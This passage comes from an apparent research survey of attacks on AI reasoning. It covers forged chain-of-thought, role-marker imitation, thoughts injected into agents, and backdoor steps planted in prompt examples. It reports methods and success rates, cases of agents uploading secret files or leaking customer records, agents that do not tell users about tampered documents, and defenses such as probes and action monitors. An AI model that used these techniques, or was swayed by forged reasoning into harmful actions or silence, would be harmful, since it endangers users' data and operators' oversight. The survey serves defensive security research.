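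The last attack comes closest to this kind of measurement, but it measured the switch from reasoning to answering, not the effect of a sentence. The training for the learned traces also took rough account of position by penalizing an early refusal more than a late one. The researchers chose that rule themselves and didn't derive it from tests on the target. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking analyzes activations and attention to explain an attack that requires no access to either.

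The attackers used much coarser knowledge, such as the fact that a model tends to consider its rules before it starts on the task, which anyone can see by reading a few traces. They found the rest by trial and error. Kuo and colleagues, for example, found that a false verdict failed and an imitation of work in progress succeeded. None of these experiments used precise measurements to design an attack, so they don't show whether doing so would have produced a stronger one.

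### Tests on newer models

Two papers describe successors to H-CoT. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related attack worked on GPT-5 and Claude 4 and did notably better than H-CoT. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks with fixed reasoning templates lack variety and adapt poorly, and proposes templates that evolve during the attack.

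Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on commercial models of 2026. They tried Reasoning Hijack and the rewording attack on GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Opus 4.8 with 100 harmful requests. They could not use the markers, which the companies control. Harm scores ranged from 14 out of 100 on Claude Opus 4.8 to 42 on GPT-5.4-nano. These scores are averages that reflect both how often a model complied and how harmful its answers were, so they can't be compared with success rates such as 94%. Planted reasoning still had some effect on these models, though it had the least effect on the most capable one.

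Of the four models targeted with the learned traces, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B was the most resistant, but the attack still succeeded on 74% of requests within five tries. The high success rates on gpt-oss still matter because anyone with a copy of the model can keep using it.

Franco (2026) ran a larger study of recent Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, but none of its attacks targeted the reasoning. The study used automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

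| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to the target's responses | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fixed disguises hardly worked any more, while attacks that adapt to the target still did. The newest model was more vulnerable than its predecessor, but Franco used a newer model to attack it, which may explain some of the difference. Of the attacks on reasoning, AutoRAN and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking adapt in this way, so they seem the most likely to keep working when the target model changes.

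AutoRAN already largely failed on Claude 4 Sonnet when Zhao and colleagues reran it in 2025. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking succeeded 94% of the time on that model, but all its targets were 2025 models. Neither Franco nor Chen and colleagues tried it on Opus 4.8 or a Fable model, so the 94% is weak evidence of how Anthropic's current models would respond to the same long puzzles.

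## Forged reasoning that a model takes for its own

Imitation reasoning influenced models in chat even when it appeared in a user message, where the role tag should have marked it as the user's words. Ye and colleagues attribute this to role confusion, in which models infer who wrote a text from its style rather than its tag, and so rely on imitation reasoning as they would on their own.

A model could resist a prompt injection in two ways. With role perception, it identifies a command as coming from a web page and ignores it because web pages have no authority to give orders. With attack memorization, it detects that a command resembles attacks from its training. Memorization fails once an attacker finds a new wording, which would not defeat role perception. Models from late 2025 scored almost perfectly on standard injection tests, but skilled people who adapted their attacks got past them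 nearly every time. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on memorization.

### An attack that depends on the confusion

To test their claim, the researchers designed a thought injection called chain-of-thought forgery. A second language model reads a harmful request and samples of the target's reasoning, then writes an argument in the same style that the rules allow the request. The attacker sends the request and the forged reasoning in one message, without retries, and needs no access to the target's weights. For models that hide their reasoning, the researchers used samples that had leaked into visible answers.

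Ye and colleagues developed the attack in late 2025 for an OpenAI red-teaming contest, which they won. At the time, OpenAI's reasoning models had a very recognizable style, with clipped sentences, certain recurring words and frequent discussion of safety rules.

In the chat experiment, the researchers sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, to six OpenAI models. The plain requests succeeded at most 4% of the time, and so did standard jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's published figures. With forged reasoning, the success rate exceeded 80% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini. It ranged from 17% to 52% on three versions of GPT-5, which had additional safety training. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it supplied the harmful information, so a harmless answer on a related topic was a failure.

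The same attack succeeded on 92% of requests to GLM-4.6, 84% to Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% to MiniMax-M2, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's models. But Ye and colleagues report no baseline for these three, and some open-weight models comply with many plain requests, as DeepSeek-R1 did in Kuo and colleagues' tests.

The second experiment used an agent that could run commands on a computer containing a file of secret credentials. The user asked it to summarize a web page. Each of 100 Wikipedia pages came in two versions, one with a hidden command to upload the file and one with the same command plus a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified it. An attack counted as successful if the agent tried to upload the file, whether or not the file arrived. The command alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding the forged paragraph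 raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on all the models.

In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted that it was not allowed to upload secrets, but then adopted the forged justification and uploaded the file.

### Separating the argument from the style

The forged paragraph adds both an argument and a style, and either could explain the result. The researchers tested them separately with two ablations, experiments that remove or spoil one component and leave the rest unchanged.

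In the logic ablation, the forged reasoning kept its style but used absurd arguments to justify approving a request, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt or owned a lucky coin. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. If the model had judged the passage as a stranger's claim, it should have rejected the absurd ones far more often. So the attack doesn't depend on a persuasive argument, but this result alone doesn't show that the model took the passage for its own reasoning, because it might comply with any text that asserts permission.

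The style ablation tests whether a bare assertion of permission is enough for the attack to succeed. A language model was told to rewrite each forged passage in ordinary prose, keeping the content but removing the features typical of the target's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in all six models. Most of the attack's success therefore depends on the style of the forged passages rather than on the assertion alone.

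The rewriting may have changed more than the passages' resemblance to reasoning. The instructions also told the model to remove repetition and unusual terminology, which could have made the passages less emphatic. Narrower changes partly ease this concern, since turning the clipped syntax into standard prose was enough to cut success to 26%.

Style may also explain a conflict with an earlier result. Ye and colleagues forged false approvals, but when Kuo and colleagues put a false approval in the user message, o1 kept refusing. o1 displayed only a summary of its reasoning, so an imitation based on that summary may have missed the style of the full reasoning. The two groups also tested different models.

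### How a role probe works

The ablations measure how changes to a model's input affect its behavior. Ye and colleagues trained role probes on the model's activations to find out which role the model assigns to a passage.

To train the probe, the researchers took 250 passages of web text that belonged to no conversation and put each one under five different tags: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. This gave 1,250 sequences, with the same words under every tag. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn to detect questions instead of the effect of the user tag, because user messages tend to be questions. The researchers also added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its tag.

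They ran these sequences through the model and recorded its activations at every token of the passages, leaving out the tags themselves. A linear classifier then learned to predict the tag from the activations. If h is the list of activations at one token, the probability that the probe gives to role r is

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

where training sets the weights w and constant b for each role, and the sum runs over all five roles. Suppose the expression in brackets is 2 for the reasoning role and 0 for the other four. The probability of reasoning is then e² / (e² + 4), or about 65%. Ye and colleagues call this probability CoTness, and they call the equivalent for the user role Userness.

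The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data. They then gave gpt-oss-20b a short conversation about growing tomatoes and changed only the tags.

| Tags on the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's messages had a CoTness of 3% and the answers 5%, so the probe separated the roles well. The other two rows are harder to explain if tags determine roles. The probe had learned only how a reasoning tag changes activations, yet it gave the reasoning almost the same score without that tag. When everything was in user tags, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the tag and the style affect the same feature inside the model, and that the style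 has the stronger effect when they disagree.

That test used only one conversation, so they repeated it with 200 conversations and four open-weight models. This time they put users' messages under tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a fake user command.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Tool score under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
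| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but the user role still scored far higher than the tool role in every model.

This larger test covered users' messages and models' answers, not reasoning. Ye and colleagues mention that the user and answer roles separated clearly in every model they examined, while the reasoning role did so less often. The reasoning role separated especially well in gpt-oss-20b, the source of most of their results on CoTness. They could not probe o4-mini or GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't release those models' activations, so the evidence of role confusion in the closed models comes only from behavior.

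Position, like style, can outweigh a tag. When the researchers moved gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt to the 100th token of a scrambled conversation, the prompt's average score for the system role was about 5%, even though it had the correct tag. Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. The model apparently treats whatever comes first as system text.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

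The researchers next applied the probes to the attacks on gpt-oss-20b. Forged reasoning in a user message had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. The forgeries probably exaggerated the features that the model associates with reasoning. Rewriting them in ordinary prose lowered their CoTness to 29% and raised their Userness from 3% to 63%.

Smaller changes to the style had smaller effects.

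| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace first-person pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped syntax into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| Remove all typical features | 20% | 10% |

The paper attributes these results to gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last success rates match the averages for all six models, and gpt-oss-20b alone exceeded 80% in the main experiment. The two columns may therefore cover different sets of models. The order is still informative because success never rises as CoTness falls.

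Details as small as a space can affect the CoTness score. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning begins directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a line. Only the version without a space raised the score considerably.

Ye and colleagues then grouped 626 attempts by CoTness score. Each request had two attempts, one with the original forgery and one with the rewritten version. Success rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest-scoring group. Part of this rise is the same effect the style ablation showed, since half the attempts used forgeries that had lost their style and would have both low scores and low success.

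Their test of ordinary prompt injections in agents avoids that problem. It used a single command to upload a secret file and varied only the text around it, in 212 ways. Some versions attributed the command to the user or a tool, some copied another model's message format, and some had nothing to do with roles. The researchers measured the Userness of the command, excluding the text around it, in 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when Userness was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

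Merely claiming a source for the command changed its Userness score. Only 24% of the versions attributed the command to the user, but those versions made up the entire top 5% of scores.

Perhaps these versions are simply better attacks, and Userness just identifies them. To check, the researchers fitted a model of the success probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + c

where c depends on the role that the surrounding text claims, and is 0.84 for the user. If the text claims to come from the user, raising Userness from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the predicted success rate from about 33% to 62%. The score therefore adds information beyond the claimed role, although two versions that claim the same role can still differ in other ways.

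### Whether the confusion causes the obedience

The probe produces its score before the model generates anything, so the outcome cannot have influenced the score. But the two could still be correlated because the wording raises the score and makes the model obey by separate routes. The style ablation shows that changing the wording changes both the score and the outcome, but not that style affects the outcome through the feature the probe measures. To show that, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

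*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), a paper from the security company Operant AI, reports more correlations. Gupta and Tembey adapted role probes to newer Qwen and Gemma models and measured how strongly injected text resembled system text. The scores separated successful injections from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5. For failed injections, the AUROC was 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. Successful injections thus resembled system text more than failed ones did in both models, though only slightly more in Gemma.

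In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) steered two models' activations along the direction that separates user text from tool text. This alone changed how often injections succeeded on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-30B, steering at a comparable strength made no difference, and Userness didn't predict success either. Steering along a different direction, based on whether the model had followed or resisted earlier injections, did change Qwen3-30B's behavior.

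This is a problem for the general theory, because a Qwen3-30B model was also one of the four in which Ye and colleagues found high Userness under tool tags. Apparently, a model can represent a passage as user text without that determining whether it obeys the passage. Even on gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich found that 96% of injected passages looked more like tool text than the legitimate record beside them did. Successful injections still had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers he examined.

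The layer at which researchers intervene also matters. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines a text's role as either an instruction to follow or data to process. The researchers found a direction for this distinction in a small Qwen model and tested it on requests that called for either a weather tool or a calculator. They replaced the model's value along the direction with the value from a request for the other tool. In layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice 82% to 98% of the time. Replacing everything except that value in these later layers changed the choice only 4% to 7% of the time.

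A probe could detect the role in the activations before changing the role had much effect, so a successful probe doesn't show where the model makes its decision. The two requests also differed in more than their role, so the replaced value may have carried other information about the tool.

All these interventions concern user commands, instructions and data. None changes CoTness while leaving a forged passage unchanged. There is therefore strong evidence that style makes forged reasoning effective, but less complete evidence that it does so by making the model mistake the passage for its own thoughts.

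### Why inserted doubts had so little effect

The success of forged reasoning seems at first to conflict with the finding by Macar and colleagues that off-policy sentences barely affected whether a model went through with blackmail. A forged approval is also off-policy, because the gpt-oss models refused nearly all the plain requests and so would hardly ever have written that a green shirt makes such a request acceptable.

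Style doesn't fully resolve the conflict. Some of the off-policy sentences in the blackmail experiment came from the same model in another context, so they presumably matched its style. They were also placed directly in its reasoning, so the model didn't have to mistake text from elsewhere for its own. Even so, it often changed its plan briefly and then returned to it. Text can therefore pass for a model's reasoning without determining what the model finally does.

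Whether the inserted text agrees with the rest of the context may matter more. Macar and colleagues inserted single sentences that questioned a plan, while the emails that had prompted the plan stayed in the context. A forgery is a whole passage with a conclusion, supports what the user has just asked for, and comes before the model has written any reasoning of its own. Struppek and colleagues had similar success on gpt-oss-120b when they replaced the model's entire safety assessment with an imitation. Nobody has yet compared the same passage in both positions, with and without the model's style, so these explanations remain untested.

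### Newer models

Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 closed frontier models could mostly resist chain-of-thought forgery, but they give no success rates for these models. The models seem to resist by flagging passages in their reasoning that don't sound like their own thinking. This check still relies on style, so a closer imitation might pass.

Ye and colleagues also expect this defence to have drawbacks. A model that cannot tell real from forged reasoning by its source has to treat both as suspect. It then puts effort into checking its own conclusions and acts on them less reliably, so the trace would predict its behaviour less well. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure any of these effects.

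Developers' documents offer limited evidence of progress. The same write-up notes that developers now test models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 against attacks that adapt to the target, but it also cites a May 2026 study in which automated injections still succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 11% on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that detect and flag injected instructions. Such probes can stop an attack even if the model still misidentifies who wrote the text.

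In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested that confusion in newer models, using fake user messages instead of forged reasoning. The messages imitated both the way users write and the markers around a real user message. Because a model may refuse some malicious tasks no matter who asks, they also had the user request the same tasks directly.

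| Model | Carries out the task when the user asks | Carries out the task when a tool result contains the fake message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Three of these models obeyed the fake message about as often as they obeyed the user. The test favored the attacker because it allowed any text in tool results, which a real application might filter.

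The results also suggest that style is only part of the explanation. Many models don't reliably tell an imitation marker from a real one. Edelman and colleagues asked models where a passage came from, using passages with either misleading content or imitation markers around random text. GPT-5.4 was more susceptible to misleading content, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never fooled by it but was fooled by imitation markers. Illendula and colleagues found that adding reasoning tags to forged thoughts made the attack succeed much more often on some models but not on others.

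Training a model to resist one kind of imitation may not protect it against the other. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading content, and it learned to do so even with examples it had not seen. But imitations of Qwen's own message markers fooled it as easily as before.

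## Injected thoughts in agents

When an agent reads a document, the decisive step is often the next thing it writes. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) found that once an agent's thought named an action, the agent usually carried it out, sometimes after objecting to it in the same thought. An attacker who can imitate or steer that thought can make the agent use its tools, which may do more damage than a harmful answer.

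### From thought to action

Nakash and colleagues studied ReAct agents, which alternate between a written thought, a tool call and the tool's result. They placed 510 prompt injections in tool results, each containing a request for one harmful action, such as a money transfer. In their main attack, foot-in-the-door, the injected text also contained a harmless request, such as a small calculation. To find out why the harmless request helped, they wrote the agent's next thought themselves.

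| Added to the prompt injection | Success on GPT-4o-mini | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless request | 65.5% | 81.8% |
| Thought that plans the harmful action | 95.4% | 87.8% |
| Harmless request, and a thought that plans only that request | 83.3% | 93.0% |
| Harmless request, and a thought that plans both actions | 95.4% | 97.1% |

A thought that planned only the calculation still made the harmful action more likely. Apparently, once the agent had started to follow the document's requests, it could take the harmful action without a harmful plan in its thoughts.

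The paper reports that injected thoughts succeeded over 95% of the time on every model when the harmless request was also present. Without that request, the rate was 77.6% on Llama 3.1 and 98.3% on Mixtral. The researchers also wrote directly in the agent's turn, which an attacker who controls only a web page could not do. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and were not trained as reasoning models. They wrote thoughts because they were prompted to.

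### Getting the agent to write the thought

*UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) describes an attack that makes the agent write the injected thought itself. An automated search samples the agent's reasoning about a task and finds places where the name of the attacker's chosen tool would fit easily. It then looks for a string that makes the agent more likely to write the name there. The attacker puts the string in something the agent will read, such as an email or a product title. After each round, the search adapts to the agent's new reasoning.

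An older method searches for a string that makes the model begin its response with a fixed phrase of agreement. This method is poorly suited to agents because they reason before they act. On 100 injections against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, it succeeded 77% of the time and UDora succeeded 99% of the time. UDora's figure counts an injection as successful if any of eight settings worked, and with one of those settings alone it succeeded 92% of the time.

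Of the attacks so far, UDora makes the most use of positions in the reasoning. But it scores a position by how readily the tool's name fits there, while resampling measures how much a sentence changes the outcome. On these injections, targeting up to four positions worked no better than targeting one. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of positions but not how they were chosen, so the results don't show whether the choice of positions mattered.

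The search needs the model's weights, or at least its token probabilities. An attack using only the probabilities made an email agent running on GPT-4o send the attacker the user's recent emails, despite instructions to keep them private. A provider can stop returning probabilities, but strings found on an open model may still work on other models. Strings developed on Llama 3.1 worked on Perplexity's search agent with little change.

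### Imitating the markers

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) imitates role tags instead of steering thoughts. The injected text arrives in a tool result but contains copies of the markers that surround system and user messages. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, this raised the average success rate from 5.18% for plain injections to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the test set that Nakash and colleagues used, the rate rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

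Chang and colleagues also tried adding imitation reasoning markers around a brief expression of agreement. On AgentDojo, this raised success from 54.8% to 66.1% on Qwen3-235B but lowered it from 51.4% to 48.6% on gpt-oss-120b. The markers contained almost no reasoning, so the test is weak evidence of what a full imitation thought would add.

### Short thoughts aimed at customer records

*I Think, Therefore I Attack*, published by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin in November 2026, tests imitation thoughts with and without markers. In the first of its two studies, Illendula and colleagues gave three open-weight models 150 fictional customer records and rules against sharing them. The records included names, account balances and Social Security numbers. The attacker could write only the user message, which contained a short imitation thought followed by a request for the data.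 Without the imitation thought, the models refused every request.

The researchers wrote 100 of these messages and ran each ten times per model, with and without thinking tags (the role tags that mark reasoning), for a total of 6,000 runs.

| Model | Runs that leaked data, without tags | Runs that leaked data, with thinking tags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
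| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

Tags more than tripled the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash. Most of this increase came from messages that exploited the structure of a model's output. These messages succeeded 1.2% of the time without tags and 17.5% with them. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The increase on Qwen3.8-27B is less certain than 1,000 runs per condition would suggest, because those runs repeat the same 100 messages.

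The study also defines a thought loosely. Some messages contained reasoning that led towards disclosure, but others only claimed that an administrator had approved access or that an earlier session had verified the user. Its rates therefore cover both imitation reasoning and ordinary false claims.

A run counted as a leak if it exposed any complete field, such as one customer's name. Of the 629 leaking runs, 67.7% exposed data only in the answer, 11.4% in both the answer and the trace, and 20.8% only in the trace. Sometimes a model's reasoning identified a probable attack but still revealed protected data.

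The attacker in this study is the user, who gains from a leak in the trace only if the service displays the trace or returns it to the user's software. Operators still have reason to care, because a filter that checks only the answer would have missed about a fifth of these leaks.

### One task in three voices

In the second study, an agent in a closed test network had to summarize a business document. The researchers had planted text in the document to get the agent to carry out one of two malicious tasks. The first was to connect to an attacker's server, which then read secret files on the agent's machine. The second, which took several steps, was to add a hidden weakness to a shared code project and publish the altered version.

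Illendula and colleagues used three kinds of planted text. One was an ordinary instruction that presented the task as a security exercise. The other two kinds were reasoning traces from the target models, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.5, produced when the researchers openly asked them to carry out the tasks. The researchers tested each model with its own reasoning and with the other model's. They ran every combination 50 times, for 1,200 runs in total.

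| Task | Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret files | MiniMax reasoning | 42% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret files | GLM reasoning | 20% | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| Secret files | Ordinary instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code project | MiniMax reasoning | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Code project | GLM reasoning | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
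| Code project | Ordinary instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary instruction, which didn't read like reasoning, failed in all 400 runs, including the 200 in which thinking tags surrounded it. Reasoning without tags succeeded at most 10% of the time. On MiniMax-M2.5, the model's own reasoning inside tags succeeded in 42% and 50% of runs.

GLM-5.2 was much harder to attack. Injecting its own reasoning worked in 16% of runs on the secret files and never on the code project, and injecting MiniMax's reasoning barely worked.

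These rates are rough. With 50 runs, an observed 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 64%. Ignoring differences in the tags, the 1,200 runs used only six texts, one for each combination of voice and task, so an apparent effect of voice could come from the wording of a single text.

### Style or plan

Illendula and colleagues note a confound in their design, since the text in the target's style also contained the target's own plan for the task. MiniMax-M2.5 may have followed its own reasoning because of the familiar style, or because the plan matched how it would have done the task anyway. They propose separating the two effects by writing the same plan in different styles and different plans in the same style.

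Other experiments give some support to each explanation. Forged reasoning lost most of its effect when Ye and colleagues removed its style but kept its content, so style can matter a lot even when the plan stays the same. But Macar and colleagues found that sentences a model had written in another context were no better at stopping its blackmail plan than sentences from a different model. If a model's own style were enough, its sentences should have had an advantage there too.

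The comparison with the ordinary instruction has a similar problem. The two reasoning traces came from models that had already agreed to do the task, so they contained a decision to comply as well as a different voice. The instruction contained only the request, and its description of a hidden security exercise may have looked suspicious in a business document. Its complete failure therefore doesn't show that voice alone made the difference.

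### What the user finds out

The researchers also recorded whether the agent's final response mentioned the planted text. When the text was the model's own reasoning in tags, MiniMax-M2.5 did not mention it in 71% of runs on the secret files and 68% on the code project, and GLM-5.2 did not mention it in 100% and 90%. When the text was the ordinary instruction, the agents usually warned the user, and they failed to mention it in at most 18% of runs.

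Several of these percentages, such as 71%, cannot come from 50 runs, so the number of runs is unclear. The percentages also include failed attacks. When GLM-5.2 read its own reasoning and ignored the malicious task, it still didn't tell the user that someone had tampered with the document.

The data only partly support Illendula and colleagues' conclusions that their most successful attacks were also the least visible and that tags discourage disclosure. Runs without a warning were most common on GLM-5.2, where the attacks rarely worked. Removing the tags made warnings more common when the injected text was MiniMax's reasoning, in one case reducing the share of runs without a warning from 92% to 22%. When the text was GLM's reasoning, removing the tags made little difference or slightly reduced warnings.

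An agent may fail to mention an injection without trying to hide it. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) analyzed 2,087 successful injections and found that agents tended to report whatever they had done last. The agent finished right after the attacker's task in about 71% of the cases it disclosed, but went back to the user's task first in about 68% of the cases it didn't disclose. For example, an agent that goes back to summarizing a document will naturally end with the summary.

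Models may also fail to report what influenced their reasoning when no tools are involved. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted hints into the reasoning of three open-weight models and compared 30,000 of the resulting responses with 15,000 ordinary ones. Illendula and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the inserted text changes answers and that models rarely disclose its influence.

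### Commercial models

Illendula and colleagues tested only open-weight models. The best evidence on commercial models comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final response. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

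Fake reasoning had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3%. The lead was narrow, with the next two strategies at 4.1% and 4.0%, and participants chose where to try each one, which may have affected the rates. The organizers had also switched off reasoning on most of the models, so Dziemian and colleagues did not establish whether fake reasoning works as well on a model that is producing its own reasoning.

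Imitation markers can still mislead more recent models. Edelman and colleagues ran a simple test in which the planted task was as harmless as the user's, so models had no safety reason to refuse it. Fake user messages with imitation markers succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. But these messages imitated a user, and no one has tested whether imitating Claude's own reasoning would work as well.

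### Why removing tags is not enough

In the sandbox, removing thinking tags from documents would have cut the success rate of attacks using MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning from 42% to 8% on one task and from 50% to 10% on the other. Some attacks would still have worked, and the tags had made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Ye and colleagues' probes of gpt-oss-20b suggest why, since they gave almost the same readings for reasoning with and without its tags.

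Illendula and colleagues also warn that removing tags can move leaks into the trace. Without tags, a larger share of the leaks appeared only in the trace: 33.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and 28.9% for GLM-5.3-Flash. But there were fewer leaks overall. Their figures imply that the number of trace-only leaks fell from 19 to 11 on GLM-5.3-Flash and rose from 18 to 33 on Qwen3.8-27B, so the warning applies only to Qwen3.8-27B.

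A filter must also recognize the tags. Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in their imitation tags, which is enough to defeat a filter that looks for exact matches. The altered tags still worked better than plain injections on all three models they tested.

A more reliable method is to let the characters through but convert them to ordinary pieces of text, so that they don't reach the model as the single special token that a genuine role tag usually becomes. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared the two forms using identical characters. Because ordinary pieces make the input longer, they also split some unrelated words in the version with special tokens, so that both versions had the same length. The benefit of the conversion is then

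Δ = ASR(special tokens) − ASR(ordinary pieces)

where ASR is the attack success rate.

The conversion's benefit was 39 to 66 percentage points on three open-weight models but only 8 on Qwen3-8B, which could still recognize the forged message from its text when it reasoned about it. Suppressing that model's reasoning raised the benefit to 50 points, so reasoning had helped the attacker regain most of what the conversion took away.

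The usual software option for this conversion covers only the tokens that a model's settings declare special. In 33 of the 67 configurations that Zhan and colleagues examined, it missed markers used around tool results. On three of the four models, an attacker could also find ordinary tokens that the model represents much like the special one. The experiments used system and user markers, so the benefit may differ for thinking tags.

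### Screening documents and checking actions

Illendula and colleagues propose treating text from an untrusted source as hostile if it reads like reasoning. A classifier trained on the deployed model's style would screen documents and tool results before the agent reads them, but they didn't build one.

Results from agent memory suggest that forged thoughts could be difficult to screen out. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tests a detector that discards stored notes unlike the agent's usual ones. Forged reasoning still succeeded 78% of the time, down from 100% without the detector, and reworded forgeries succeeded 85% of the time on both GPT models tested. But an agent's notes normally contain reasoning and business documents rarely do, so forged thoughts should stand out more in business documents. A screen would still have trouble with documents that legitimately contain model output,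 such as logs of an agent's earlier work.

Edelman and colleagues built a related defence that uses the model's activations instead of the style of the text. Software already tracks which text in the context came from a tool. A probe estimates which role the model assigns to that text, and the system raises an alarm if the role doesn't match the source. The researchers trained the probe on conversations filled with random tokens, with no examples of attacks, yet it separated clean inputs from fake user messages almost perfectly and with few false alarms. Operators need access to the activations to use this defence, and the results cover imitation of users, not of reasoning.

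Illendula and colleagues also propose defenses that apply after the agent has read the text. They recommend using filters to scan everything the model writes, including its trace, and monitors to audit each tool call instead of relying on the final response. They also recommend confining the agent to a sandbox and alerting the user to actions unrelated to the task. For example, a new network connection is suspicious while an agent is summarizing a document, even if no one can tell what prompted it.

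Some evidence supports checking actions. Lee and colleagues tested a defence that checks before each tool call whether the call serves the user's task. It lowered ChatInject's success rate from 17.1% to 2.2% on Qwen3-235B and from 32.1% to 5.4% on Llama 3.3.

Nakash and colleagues had another model review the agent's thoughts before it acted. When the reviewer judged whether proceeding was safe, foot-in-the-door attacks succeeded at most 12.7% of the time, down from between 65.5% and 96.0%, but it also flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts. A reviewer that looked only for signs of hesitation raised no false alarms, but the attacks still succeeded 62.0% to 85.6% of the time. Many of the agents evidently showed no clear doubts before they complied.

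Illendula and colleagues also advise organizations not to reveal which model they use, since an attacker needs to know the model to copy its reasoning. Secrecy may delay an attack but may not prevent it, because GLM's reasoning worked on MiniMax-M2.5 in up to 20% of runs. Their advice to test the deployed model by attacking it with text in its own reasoning style is easier to follow. A test that used only the ordinary instruction would have found no successful attacks on either model in 400 runs.

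## Reasoning steps planted in training data and agent memory

An attacker who injects thoughts into documents has to reach the agent while it is working. Other attackers prepare the decisive step beforehand by tampering with a model's examples, weights or training data, or with an agent's stored records. Most of these attacks plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase, is present.

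### An extra step in the examples

People often put a few solved problems in a prompt to show a model how to reason. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) added a trigger phrase to the question and an extra step to the solution in some of these examples. When a new question contained the phrase, the model added the same step to its own solution. In one case, it worked out a GDP forecast correctly and then multiplied it by 2.1.

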